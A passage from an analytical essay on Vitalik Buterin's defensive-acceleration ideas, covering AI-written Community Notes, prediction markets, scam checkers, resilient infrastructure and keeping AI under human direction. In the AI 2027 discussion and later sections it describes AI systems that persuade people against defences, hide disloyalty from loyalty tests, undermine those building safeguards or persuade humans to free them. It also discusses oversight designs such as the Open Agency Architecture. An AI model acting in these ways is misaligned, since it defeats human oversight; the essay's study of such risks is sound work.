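Real posts fade at different rates, and notes do more good on those that circulate for days. Still, speed matters more here than a better-written note. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before anyone writes a note and another 7.2 hours before raters reach a verdict, close to the third row of the table. It also found that 87.9 percent of the notes never received enough ratings for a verdict. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025)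 found that replies correcting a post tend to come before the first note, whatever the topic. However, no bridging algorithm helps readers decide which of those replies to believe.

Notes have less effect on the people they correct. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) started from 36,077 matched pairs of misleading posts. In each pair, one post displayed a note and the other had notes that were never displayed. The corrected accounts did not detectably reduce their misleading posting afterward. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports studies in which corrected users posted less often overall and seemed to put more thought into what they did post. These findings are compatible, but neither suggests that a correction stops habitual spreaders of rumors from continuing to spread them.

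### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outsiders run AI programs that write notes on posts users have flagged, for example by requesting a note or asking X's chatbot whether a claim is true. X labels these notes as AI-written, and people rate them the same way as any other note. Each program has a daily quota that depends on its hit rate, the share of its notes that raters judge helpful minus the share they judge unhelpful. A hit rate of 10 percent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 percent allows the maximum of 500. Human authors have a hit rate of about 1.4 percent.

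SpaceXAI runs the largest of these programs, the Community Writer. It predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note, drafts several versions with two Grok models, discards weak drafts and withdraws published notes that raters dislike. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 it produced 52 percent of all notes that X showed, while using 22 percent of the ratings. Among posts on which at least one other author proposed a note, it proposed one first 60 percent of the time. The daily number of helpful notes from all authors, AI and human, rose 86 percent in the year after X opened the system to AI.

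The program's builders reported those figures, and part of its efficiency comes from choosing posts where a note is likely to succeed. Li and Bakker ran an outside test with their own AI program, which wrote 1,614 notes from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI notes scored about 10 points higher than the human ones with centrist raters, nearly as much higher with left-leaning raters, but only about 1 point higher with right-leaning raters. That gap matters because the bridging algorithm rewards approval from both sides.

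X showed 13 percent of the AI notes and 18 percent of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute the gap to timing. Their program had no access to a post until enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first and collected more ratings. Among raters who judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. None of these scores measures accuracy, and a program trained to please raters will learn their blind spots as well as their standards.

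The arrangement partly fits d/acc. Contributors still decide which notes appear, anyone may apply to run a program, and SpaceXAI has published the Community Writer's code. But one company now drafts half of the corrections on its own platform with its own AI models. Raters can only judge notes that someone has written, so the company influences which posts get corrected. Human authors still limit that influence, since 30 percent of the posts with a helpful note had only human-written ones.

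### Finding agreement and pricing predictions

Pol.is applies a similar idea to decisions. Participants write short statements about a disputed question and vote to agree or disagree with each other's. The software groups people who vote alike, then looks for statements that win support in every group. If a town splits over a new road, residents may discover that both camps want a lower speed limit on the old one. Buterin wants communities such as Ethereum's to use such tools for contentious choices, which developers now mostly settle on calls among themselves. An earlier Ethereum tool, Carbonvote, weighted votes by how much of the currency each person held, so a few wealthy holders dominated the result. He would instead combine several signs of membership, such as attending events and working on the software. Pol.is can show where people agree, but somebody still needs the authority to act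 on it.

Prediction markets let people bet on future events. A contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so someone who knows the odds are 50 percent can buy a contract at 30 cents and expect to gain 20 cents. People who bet on a confident prediction lose money if it is wrong. During the fight over Sam Altman's job, Buterin found the market on Polymarket useful because it showed which of the hourly revelations changed the likely outcome. He concedes that such markets are often flawed, but thinks influencers who confidently predict the coming year are often worse. Markets also need a question with a clear answer, so they cannot settle whether a post was misleading.

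Buterin considers low trading volume a major practical flaw of all but the most famous prediction markets, and suggests letting AIs trade in them. Suppose a program always offers to trade in a market and a sponsor covers its losses. Under a rule devised by the economist Robin Hanson, a trader who moves the price from *p* to *q* gains *b* × ln(*q*/*p*) if the event happens and *b* × ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't, where the sponsor chooses *b*. With *b* at $100 and a starting price of 50 cents, the sponsor can lose at most $69. A trader who correctly believes the odds are 80 percent can expect to earn about $19 by moving the price to 80 cents. Few people would spend an afternoon researching a local planning dispute for $19, but an AI that can do the research for $1 would make a profit on average.

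The plan depends on the AIs forecasting better than the few people who would otherwise trade, and on the AIs differing from one another. A hundred copies of the same model would probably make the same mistakes, so the market price would reflect one opinion rather than many independent ones.

### Assistants that check messages and links

Community Notes protects people only on X, while scams arrive by text message, email and phone. Buterin's example of a personal defense is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that checks web links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumors. It scans on the user's own phone, so people can check private messages without giving them to a company. Buterin thinks such apps could become far more personal and powerful, and that scam protection is a natural market for them.

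Buterin wants protection against scams built into wallets and browsers. MetaMask, a popular digital wallet, already blocks sites listed in a database of known scams, but this misses scams too new to be listed. An AI model that reads the scammer's message could catch these. He also proposed that wallets explain what a transaction will do before the user signs it, and that browsers show something like Community Notes across the whole internet.

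An assistant that screens messages for scams must rarely raise a false alarm. Suppose one message in a thousand is a scam, and the assistant catches 95 percent of scams but also flags 1 percent of honest messages. Out of 100,000 messages, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 999, so fewer than one warning in eleven would be right and people would learn to ignore them. For half the warnings to be right, it could flag only about one honest message in a thousand. Scammers can also download the same app and rewrite a message until it passes, and the hopes and fears they exploit can't be repaired like a software flaw.

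### A persuader against "you plus" an analyzer

In his 2025 reply to *AI 2027*, Buterin considered a much stronger opponent, a superintelligence that would not need to defeat air filters or secure computers if it could convince people that they didn't need them and that anyone building defenses was a criminal. The June 2026 preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al.) reported that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Getting someone to donate is much easier than talking a whole society out of defending itself, but the results mean that the most skilled humans no longer mark the upper limit of persuasion.

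One of Buterin's two remedies is a less uniform information system, in which a persuader has to win over many separate communities. He thinks the internet is already moving this way as people leave Twitter for smaller networks, and he welcomes the change even though it is chaotic. But it could weaken Community Notes, which he is also enthusiastic about. A bridging algorithm needs people who disagree to rate the same notes, and this would happen less often if the left gathered on one network and the right on another.

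The other remedy is an AI that runs on the user's own device and acts in that user's interest. Buterin wants a super-persuader to face "you plus" a slightly less intelligent analyzer. The analyzer's job is easier in one respect, because a single contradiction can expose a lie. But a good persuader may use only true statements. To stop a city from buying air filters, the persuader could cite the trial in English care homes that found no benefit and omit that the filters had hardly run. The analyzer would need to know that fact to spot the omission.

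Universal adoption would be hard to do quickly, so Buterin would first equip politicians, civil servants and programmers at important companies. He thinks their judgment matters most if everything important happens within one election cycle, as in *AI 2027*. In his experience, many of them already consult several AIs when they make decisions.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, reposted Buterin's essay with comments on the forum LessWrong in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, joined the discussion. He had not yet read the essay, but he repeated a question he puts to anyone who expects defensive AI to stay ahead: where is the AI that he can use to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis? These are delusions that take hold or deepen during long conversations with chatbots. He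 asked why nobody had built such an AI beforehand, and added that even the Covid pandemic had not led governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous.

The history of Community Notes partly supports him. Twitter began testing it in January 2021, about fifteen years after the site opened, and AI authors joined more than four years later. People do build information defenses, but usually only once the harm is familiar. A person with a delusion is also unlikely to open an app that would challenge it. X users see notes without installing or requesting anything, and a chatbot that detected warning signs could interrupt in the same way. But that protection would depend on the company that makes the chatbot, and Buterin wanted to avoid that kind of dependence.

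Kokotajlo's main objection concerns loyalty. In the ending of *AI 2027* where humanity dies, nobody works out how to make an AI loyal to anyone, though the leading company wrongly believes it has. Running a model on a personal device keeps messages private and stops a company from changing the model overnight, but it doesn't change the goals the model learned in training. Publishing the model's parameters doesn't reveal those goals either, because nobody can yet reliably infer a model's goals from its parameters.

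Kokotajlo also asked who would build the analyzers. Officials would need one from a company whose AI was both trustworthy and nearly as capable as the leader's. In his scenario, the only close rival is a Chinese company that raced just as recklessly, and American officials would not trust its product anyway. He predicted that if Buterin wrote his own version of the scenario, nobody would be able to build the analyzers until 2028, when the leading AI might already be undermining whoever tried. He agreed that if superintelligence comes later, there will be more time to develop and distribute defenses.

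Eli Lifland, who also worked on *AI 2027*, replied that whether people could tell if an AI was loyal mattered more than whether they could build a loyal one of human ability. A loyalty test would help Buterin's case, since buyers who had one would not have to trust the maker. But Lifland thought a superintelligence could probably keep people from discovering such a test, though an AI only somewhat smarter than humans might struggle to. Without a test, people could still compare analyzers from several makers and investigate disagreements. That would catch a bias peculiar to one analyzer, but not a fault that similar training had given to all of them.

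## Resilient physical infrastructure

The fact-checking systems and personal assistants that Buterin hopes will protect public debate need electricity and an internet connection, which wars and storms often cut off. Buterin calls the infrastructure that keeps these basics running more underrated than missile shields such as Israel's Iron Dome, because he expects broken supply chains to cause most deaths in a nuclear war. He also thinks tools for living without long supply chains are unlikely to be useful for attack. He is claiming that this infrastructure is more neglected, so he could be right even if a good missile shield would save more lives.

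### What would kill most people in a nuclear war

Buterin told 80,000 Hours that "basically everyone agrees" that most deaths in a nuclear war would come from supply chain disruption. Famine models support the idea that most people would die after the explosions, but less clearly that supply chains would be the reason. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate by Xia and colleagues that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill over 2 billion people, and one between Russia and the United States over 5 billion. Their model simulates how soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, block sunlight and cool the Earth, then calculates how much food farms and fisheries would still produce.

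| War in the model | Deaths from the weapons | Deaths from famine within two years | Enough food if all countries shared it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 27 million | 255 million | Yes |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | Only if people wasted nothing and ate all the crops now fed to animals |
| United States, Russia and others, 4,400 weapons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | No |

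The famine figures assume that countries stop trading food and that each one keeps as many of its people alive as it can. In the model, famine kills 9 to 15 times as many people as the weapons do, so the model would have to overestimate famine deaths by about that factor for the explosions to be the main cause of death.

The cause of the famine depends on the size of the war. In the largest one, the world's crops yield about 90 percent fewer calories by the third and fourth years, so even perfect supply chains would have little food to move. In the smaller wars, the world could in principle still feed everyone, and people starve largely because food stops crossing borders. This fits Buterin's claim, but it supports keeping trade going rather than living without it. Cold does the most damage to farms in the far north, so a Canadian village that relied on its own fields could starve while Australia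 still had wheat.

Xia and colleagues did not model failed power grids or fuel shortages. They expect destroyed infrastructure and broken supply chains to matter most inside the countries at war, but they did not estimate the resulting deaths.

Scientists also disagree about the soot. *Extinction of the human species* contrasts these estimates with work by Reisner and colleagues, who predict less soot and milder effects. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an evidence review that Congress authorized in 2021 (Ross 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*), found the greatest uncertainty in how cities would burn and how people and economies would respond. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the reviewers wanted researchers to study the whole range of possible outcomes and focus less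 on extreme cases. The claim that "basically everyone agrees" is therefore too strong. If little soot rises, the number of deaths will depend mainly on how people respond, such as whether governments ban food exports, which is among the hardest things to predict.

### Satellite internet and its owner

Buterin's favorite example of resilient infrastructure is Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Bombs can destroy phone masts and cut cables, but a Starlink user needs only a small dish, some power and a view of the sky. A dish costs a few hundred dollars, and the service charges a monthly fee. Buterin said Starlink was crucial to keeping Ukraine connected during the first year and a half of the full-scale war. He told 80,000 Hours that he wanted a "Starlink of electricity" and a "Starlink of food", meaning power and food that each village could produce for itself.

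Starlink frees its users from local cables but makes them depend on SpaceX. In 2022, Elon Musk, who controls the company, refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. He may have had good reasons, but one person made a decision that affected the course of a war. In July 2025, a software failure at SpaceX cut off users around the world for about two and a half hours. Starlink does badly by the standard Buterin set for Ethereum in March 2026. According to Blockchain Commons, he described Ethereum as a "sanctuary technology" and said it should prevent any single person or organization from winning total control of cyberspace.

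Satellite links can also help attackers. In *We've Seen Autonomous Warfare and We're in Trouble*, Creedican and Xen, an anonymous American veteran who has experience fighting alongside Ukrainian forces, argue that the United States should build a large drone force. They describe Ukrainian units that combine direct radio, relays, phone networks and satellites to strike targets as far as 300 kilometers away. A town could likewise avoid relying on any single network by keeping its own local radio links. These are much slower than Starlink, but they could carry text messages and emergency calls when the satellite service fails or its owner switches it off.

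### Solar panels and batteries

Most rooftop solar systems shut down when the grid fails, so that they don't send current into lines that repair crews are working on. To keep the lights on, a house also needs a battery and equipment that can disconnect it from the grid.

A household could run a refrigerator, a few lights, phones and a satellite dish on about 2.5 kilowatt-hours a day. Panels rated at 800 watts would produce 3.2 kilowatt-hours on a day with the equivalent of four hours of full sun, and a 5 kilowatt-hour battery would cover two days without solar power. Air conditioning or electric heating would need a much larger system.

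The climate campaigner Bill McKibben describes small portable kits of this kind. He writes in *Solar as Solidarity* that nearly three months after Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica, ten percent of the power company's customers across large areas still had no electricity. People with solar panels were much better off. He notes that such a kit would also work if fuel ran out or a government cut the power, and that its payback time depends on local electricity prices. For example, a $2,000 kit that replaces 3 kilowatt-hours a day would pay for itself in about six years at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, and in about fifteen years at 12 cents. Many poor households can't pay $2,000 upfront, so they would need loans or public money.

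Households can't make their own solar panels, and China has more than 80 percent of the world's capacity at every main stage of panel production. But a cutoff of panels would do harm far more slowly than a cutoff of fuel. If panels last 25 years, a country replaces about 4 percent of them each year, so it would still have about 92 percent after a two-year embargo, whereas a diesel generator stops as soon as its tank is empty. Batteries are the weaker part of the system because they wear out sooner than panels. In *Night Into Day*, McKibben expects batteries to matter as much as panels and wind turbines over the next few years.

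A more immediate danger is remote control of solar inverters, the devices that convert a panel's current for household use. Many inverters connect to their manufacturer over the internet, and a hacker or a hostile government could use that connection to switch off the inverters in thousands of homes at once. Owners can avoid this by choosing equipment that works offline.

Solar panels would also help least in a nuclear winter, the disaster Buterin begins his argument with, because the soot that ruins harvests would dim the panels too. They protect people much better against storms, fuel shortages and attacks on power stations.

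### Food without long supply chains

When Russia's invasion stopped Ukraine's grain ships in 2022, importers in the Middle East and Africa faced shortages and higher prices. That July, the United Nations and Turkey negotiated a deal that let the ships sail again. Local farms could not have replaced the grain within a few months, and dry countries such as Egypt could not grow all their own wheat at any reasonable cost. For most food shocks, it is cheaper to have a second supplier and stored grain than to be self-sufficient.

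Local production matters more if trade stops for years. Researchers at ALLFED, a nonprofit that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, look for "resilient foods" that could replace ordinary harvests, such as seaweed and cold-tolerant crops. Existential Crunch's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* argues that the long-term effects of a nuclear war will depend crucially on how the food system adapts, and calls for small field trials under simulated nuclear winter conditions to improve the evidence. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* worked out balanced diets for the largest war in the table above. Its results remain uncertain partly because many of these foods need factories or transport, and nobody knows how much industry, energy and trade would survive.

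New Zealand is well placed to feed itself, since it exports far more food than it eats. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines which crops could feed the country if a nuclear winter came and all its trade ended, even with Australia. Planting and harvesting those crops would take fuel, however, and New Zealand has relied on imported fuel since it closed its only oil refinery in 2022.

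### Local factories and self-sufficient towns

Buterin hopes that villages will one day make their own vaccines with a "bio printer". The best example of dispersed manufacturing since 2022 is weapons production in Ukraine, where small workshops assemble huge numbers of drones, largely from Chinese parts. This shows that local manufacturing can grow quickly and survive bombing. It also weakens Buterin's claim that tools for self-sufficiency are unlikely to help attackers. The claim holds for seeds and water filters, but a general-purpose workshop can also make weapons.

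Self-sufficiency can also help an aggressor withstand sanctions, which countries often use to try to stop a war without fighting. Sanctions work by cutting off supplies. Russia produces its own food and fuel, and it has kept fighting in Ukraine despite severe sanctions. If every country could supply itself, all would be safer from blockades, but peaceful countries would have less power over violent ones.

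A town can be resilient without being independent. Babcock Ranch in Florida kept its power on through Hurricane Ian in September 2022. It has buried power lines and gets much of its electricity from a solar farm, but a large utility owns the farm and the town is still connected to the grid. Newsio describes a smaller Florida neighborhood, planned with its own solar network, where a local power company involved in the project expects fewer blackouts because the electricity comes from inside the neighborhood. In both places, residents gain protection while a utility stays in charge, so the arrangement serves the defensive part of d/acc better than the decentralized part.

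Buterin also counts settlements on other planets as defense, since people there might survive a disaster on Earth. Even if they prove impossible for now, he expects the recycling and food-growing technology they require to be useful on Earth. He concedes that a hostile superintelligence might reach Mars as well.

### Where Buterin draws the line on weapons

Buterin accepts some military hardware, and his map of defenses includes missile shields. He objects to relying on whoever has the best weapons to stay on the right side. He told 80,000 Hours that Ukraine, without a real navy, had cheaply destroyed a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, and that making every island impossible to attack might be good. But he also warned that an engineer who starts building weapons to help Ukraine may see "something completely different" a year later in Gaza. In 2025, he said militaries are the most likely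 source of an AI catastrophe because they are willing to do frightening things, they make mistakes, and governments usually exempt them from safety rules.

Even a rocket defense system like Iron Dome is hard to classify as purely defensive. It has saved many Israeli civilians, but it also let Israel's government fight in Gaza with less risk to its own cities. Whether that made the region safer depends on how one judges the war, and Buterin does not want d/acc to rest on that kind of judgment.

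The case for including air defense is that some infrastructure is too large to spread across rooftops. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, according to IT Brew's *Drones are introducing “three-dimensional” security risks* (2026). Jaz Banga, the head of Airspace Defense, told a security conference that a drone carrying a gun can fly past the best cameras and metal detectors. He also said that more than 14,000 anonymous drone flights take place over New York City every month. Banga has a commercial interest in the threat, but the Gulf strikes are separate evidence of it. Batteries and stored food reduce the harm after a strike but don't stop a drone from hitting a hospital.

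Detecting drones raises fewer objections than shooting them down. In IT Brew, Tom Patterson of the consulting firm Accenture recommends scanners that pick up a drone's radio signals. A hospital could run its own scanner, and a scanner can't hurt anyone. But Xen and Creedican report that Ukrainian operators steer some drones through fiber-optic cables, which give off no radio signal, and that more drones now use AI to fly with less human control. To stop these drones, a defender needs cameras, microphones or radar to find them and something that can bring them down. Most ways of bringing down drones could also be used to attack, which is the problem Buterin wanted to avoid. For example, a small drone that can ram an attacker can also carry a bomb.

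### What AI adds

Most of these defenses, including solar panels, batteries, stored grain and cold-tolerant seeds, work without AI. Even the New Zealand study used mathematical optimization, a much older technique, to choose its crops.

AI is more useful where conditions change quickly. A power grid must match supply to demand at every moment, which gets harder when millions of rooftop solar panels produce power that varies with cloud cover. Forecasting models can predict that output and schedule battery charging. For a single town, a simpler rule may be enough, such as charging the battery whenever the weather service warns of a storm. Narrow AI models that recognize sounds or images can also help drone detectors distinguish drones from birds, though similar software can help an attacking drone find its target.

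A town that uses AI to manage its power and battery storage should run the AI on local equipment. If it runs in a distant data center, a storm that cuts the town's internet connection will disable the AI just when people most need the battery.

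## Keeping AI under human direction

A town that runs its power-management AI on local equipment still has to decide how much the AI may do without asking anyone. Buterin's general answer to that question has three stages, which he says are far from original to him. Buterin restated them in January 2025:

1. Today, build AI as tools rather than as highly autonomous agents.
2. Next, use virtual reality, muscle sensors and brain-computer interfaces to tighten the feedback between people and AI. A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain and sometimes sends signals back.
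3. Over time, move toward a superintelligence that closely combines machines and people.

Buterin compares the AI he wants to "mecha suits for the human mind". In Japanese science fiction, a mecha suit is giant armor that moves as its pilot directs. He fears AI that instead keeps itself running and pursues its own projects. Because a suit would do something catastrophic only if its pilot wanted it to, this design protects people from an AI that goes wrong by itself. d/acc would still need its defenses against murderous pilots. Buterin expects that making users legally liable for harm would push companies toward this kind of AI.

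### What makes an AI a tool

In 2023, Buterin used image-making to show the difference. The best-known image generators took one instruction and did everything else. Someone who asks for a red house by a lake gets a finished picture. If the roof is wrong, she has to rewrite the request, and the lake may change too. In the kind of editor Buterin prefers, either she or the AI makes a rough draft and they take turns improving it. She selects the roof and asks for slate, rejects two attempts, paints the chimney herself and asks the AI to match the light. Buterin had tried a Photoshop feature that fills in part of a picture, and found that it took some getting used to but worked quite well.

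The person makes one decision with the generator and perhaps twenty with the editor, even though the same trained model could run both. Whether an AI is a tool therefore depends largely on the software around it. This makes the first stage hard to enforce. A company can release a model inside an editor, but a user can connect the same model to a program that keeps prompting it until a job is finished. If the model is open-weight, the company can't prevent this.

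Buterin returned to the point in February 2026, when he criticized a developer's agent for "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs, meaning how much an AI does between human corrections. Suppose a job takes 20 steps and the AI makes a mistake on 5 percent of them. Whenever a person checks the work, she spots any mistake made since the last check, and the AI redoes all the steps since then. The table compares this AI with one that makes a mistake on 0.1 percent of steps.

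| When the person checks | Checks needed (5% mistakes) | Steps of work (5% mistakes) | Checks needed (0.1% mistakes) | Steps of work (0.1% mistakes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 21 | 21 | 20 | 20 |
| After every 5 steps | 5 | 26 | 4 | 20 |
| Only at the end | 3 | 56 | 1 | 20 |

With the weaker AI, checking only at the end nearly triples the work. With the better AI, 19 of the 20 checks save almost no work. A company that considers only the amount of work will lengthen the feedback distance as AI improves, without anyone deciding that humans should give up control.

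The table leaves out mistakes that nobody can undo, such as a payment to a thief or a deleted archive. It also assumes that the person notices every mistake, even those the AI has hidden. Buterin worries most about rare and irreversible disasters, and people are tempted to stop checking because such disasters are rare.

### The Open Agency Architecture

When a job is too long for a person to approve every step, the designer must choose where human judgment matters most. Buterin pointed to the Open Agency Architecture, which the researcher David Dalrymple proposed in 2022. As Buterin describes it, the architecture splits an AI "mind" into separate components for making plans, carrying them out and interpreting information from the outside world, and puts feedback from a variety of people between the components.

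Suppose a city wants to spend less on electricity for its water pumps. A system built this way might work as follows:

1. One component interprets the sensors and reports the pressure in each district. Engineers compare the report with a few gauges that they read themselves.
2. Another component proposes several pumping schedules. It has no means of operating a pump.
3. Engineers, the hospital and residents of the highest district examine the schedules and choose one.
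4. A third component runs the chosen schedule and cannot change it.
5. The interpreting component reports the results, and the engineers check the gauges again.

Separating the components limits the damage that each can do. If the planning component had learned a bad goal, it would have to produce a schedule that served that goal and still satisfied people with different interests. The interpreting component is the weak point because if it overstates the pressure in the highest district, everyone may approve a harmful schedule in good faith, so the engineers need their own gauges. Separation also helps less if all three components are copies of one model, since they would probably share blind spots.

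Buterin argues that human feedback in general gives people less reason to hand the overall planning to the AI, because they take part in each decision, and that this makes the AI less likely to act against human values on its own. Human approval takes time, however. A pumping schedule can wait a day for it, but a power grid has to balance supply and demand every second, so grid operators would have to approve rules in advance and let the AI act within them.

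### Tools that answer to their user

An AI on a company's servers may be under human direction, but the people directing it work for the company. In February 2026, Buterin proposed that the Ethereum community build software to give users more control over AI. He wanted local models, private payment for AI services, verification on the user's own device, and AI that audits things for the user. He thinks local and open-weight models have improved a great deal, but that most open-source AI projects do not prioritize privacy, security or resistance to censorship.

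Private payment matters because many people will still need a more capable model than their own device can run. The company that runs the model can ordinarily link every question to a customer's account, but a zero-knowledge proof can prevent this. The customer might deposit $20 and keep a secret code. With each question, she sends a proof that she knows the code for some deposit with money left, plus a one-time number that stops her from spending the same cent twice. At one cent per question, the deposit pays for 2,000 questions, and the company can't tell whether any two came from the same person. It still sees the questions, so someone who asks about her own street or illness may identify herself.

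Users can verify some of what they would otherwise still have to take on trust. Suppose the company promises that its server runs a program that stores nothing. A secure chip in the server can sign a statement identifying the program. The customer's laptop can then compare that statement with the published code, though the customer must still trust the chip's maker.

Cryptographers have long advised people to verify rather than trust, but few people have the skill or time to do so. An AI could do some of the checking for them. Before a user signs a cryptocurrency transaction, a model on her laptop could examine the code behind it and warn her if signing would let a website empty her wallet, much as scam-checking apps warn about messages. In his story set in 2042, Buterin imagines a similar helper for daily life. A person with an immune condition has a local, open-source assistant that recommends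 restaurants. During an outbreak it suggests only places with safe air, and the person decides where to eat.

These proposals would be useful because they would stop a company from spying on a user or secretly changing her assistant. But none of them ensures that the model has good goals, which was Kokotajlo's objection to personal analyzers.

In early March 2026, Buterin urged Ethereum developers to build free, open-source tools that let people communicate, organize and manage resources despite pressure from governments, companies or society, according to the newsletter of Flashbots, an Ethereum research company. He returned to this idea of sanctuary technologies in a May podcast with two interviewers, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026). They discussed the danger of relying too much on automated systems and why learning and thinking for oneself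 may become more important as AI improves.

The May conversation raises a problem that better software cannot solve. Someone who accepts every suggestion in the picture editor without looking gives feedback at each step, but the AI is making the picture. In 2025, Buterin defined the agency he wants to preserve as freedom from interference, including by "superintelligent bots", together with the knowledge and resources to shape one's own life. Software can protect people from interference, but people lose their knowledge if they stop using it.

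### Competition against people who keep control

Buterin himself argued against relying on tools. In 2023, he called the arrangement in *Star Trek*, where very capable computers take orders from ordinary humans, an "incredibly unstable equilibrium". The human giving the orders is less intelligent than the machine and has less information. He argued that if there is any competition, civilizations in which humans "take a back seat" will outperform those in which humans insist on control. The machines might also persuade humans to free them. He asked readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old child, and guessed that most could persuade the child to sign a paper setting them free.

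He was writing about superintelligence, but the argument also applies to weaker AI. A firm whose staff approve every step is at a disadvantage against firms whose agents work all night, and the disadvantage grows as the agents make fewer mistakes.

How much of a competitive disadvantage it is to keep humans in control of AI depends on how much the delay helps rivals. Rich countries keep jury trials although judges alone would be quicker, and no rival has overtaken them for that reason. Delay can also help the side that accepts it. Buterin credits people "in the loop" with preventing nuclear wars, and a country that avoids starting a war over a false alarm is better off than one whose machines respond at once. The competitive argument against human control is strongest where speed decides the outcome and the loser gets no second chance, as in some kinds of warfare.

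Buterin accepts that tools will not be enough in the long run. He thinks someone will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, unless a world government can detect every small group experimenting on its own computers. No group of people operating tools by hand could compete with such an AI.

Vitalik Buterin considered two other ways to handle superintelligence. One was a single international body that would build it under careful rules, but respondents to his polls preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly by any group he named. The other was "polytheistic AI", in which many companies develop many AIs so that none becomes dominant. His experience with Ethereum made him doubt that such a balance would last. Ethereum's computers run several competing programs, and the community wants no program to run more than half of the network. The share of the leading program,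 Prysm, fell from above 70 percent to under 45 percent, but only because people worked to reduce it. Superintelligent AIs acting independently would be harder to balance, since the strongest might improve itself and get far ahead of the others. He thinks that even if the balance held, humans would live as pets.

### Whether merging with AI would help

Buterin's remaining option is for people to become part of the superintelligence. His outline starts with brain-computer interfaces, followed by biological improvements to the brain and perhaps eventually uploading, which means running a person's mind on a computer.

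He expects brain-computer interfaces to shorten the exchange between a person and a machine from seconds to milliseconds and to reduce the mental effort of asking for help. But much of the delay in a human decision comes from thinking. Suppose a person needs 60 seconds to approve an AI's proposal, including 20 to read it and reply. A perfect interface would cut the total to 40 seconds. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster could make the same decision in 0.06 seconds, so the person would still take almost 700 times as long. Interfaces could make tools far more pleasant and useful, but only the later stages, which change the brain or replace it, could answer the competition argument.

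Brain implants were also slower than ordinary speech when Buterin wrote his first essay. In 2023, teams at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco turned paralyzed people's attempts to speak into words at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of normal conversation. This greatly helped people who could not talk, but gave healthy people no reason to have brain surgery. Muscle sensors worn on the wrist don't require surgery, but they detect only what a person is already trying to do with her hand.

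Buterin acknowledged that this path is irreversible, that it could widen the advantage of powerful people, and that a device able to read and write thoughts is dangerous. He wants a security-focused open-source movement to lead the work, rather than companies with secret designs. But his 2025 essay lists brain-computer interfaces, wrist sensors and eye tracking among the fields whose leading projects are proprietary. He also argued that a gap between enhanced and unenhanced people already exists, because some can use ChatGPT and others can't. That comparison is weak, since people can stop using ChatGPT at any time.

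Merging also makes Buterin's May 2026 concern harder to address. A person can look away from an AI's suggestions on a screen and form her own opinion, but if they arrived as thoughts, she might not know which ideas were hers. Buterin calls uploading the "ultimate d/acc for physical security", because protecting a person would become a matter of keeping backups. Backups would count as protection only for those who believe that a restored copy would be the same person.

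Timing is another problem. Buterin gives no dates for his stages and wrote in 2025 that superintelligence might take five years or fifty. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarized a November conversation in which Kokotajlo and another AI researcher, Ege Erdil, estimated the chance that, before 2029, AI will rapidly improve until it is more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent and Erdil at about 20 percent. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, which would leave no time even to test implants in healthy people. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which might be late enough for better interfaces but probably not for uploading. Merging can serve as a long-term goal, but unless progress is slow, something else has to keep people safe until it is possible.

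### How far practice had moved by 2026

By 2026, people, including some in Buterin's own community, had already left the first stage in the narrow sense that they let an AI work for long stretches without approval. On the busiest days Hirai describes, he would have about one minute for each AI-written change he approves, even if he did nothing else for ten hours.

When a proof checker can verify an AI's work, it makes up for much of the missing supervision. The AI goes a long time without human feedback, but it has little room to do harm before the check. The same arrangement would be reckless for an agent that sends money, because no checker can prove that a payment is wise and nobody may be able to get the money back. *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, an article about the cryptocurrency industry, mentions growing interest in kits for putting AI agents into digital wallets,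 which are much harder to reconcile with Buterin's plan.

Human review also falls behind when AI produces work faster than people can examine it. By November 2026, outside security firms had reviewed only about one in six of the possible software flaws that Anthropic's AI had found. Reviewers can examine the most serious cases first, but an AI then usually has to help decide which ones look serious.

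### Verdon's case for open competition

Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, disagrees with the premise that people should steer AI in this way. His podcast debate with Buterin first appeared in March 2026, and the venture capital firm a16z rereleased it on 9 April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Eddy Lazzarin of a16z crypto moderated, and Shaw Walters, whose company Eliza Labs makes software for building AI agents, also took part. According to a16z crypto's episode notes, the debate had separate segments on whether to slow AI down and on autonomous agents and "artificial life".

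*Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?* gives a fuller account of Verdon's position, but it relies on another outlet's report and quotes neither man. In that account, Verdon argues that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than regulation or built-in technical constraints can concentrate it. He also argues that if careful developers slow down to build safeguards, less scrupulous ones will take the lead, and that decentralized systems may be too slow and fragmented to matter.

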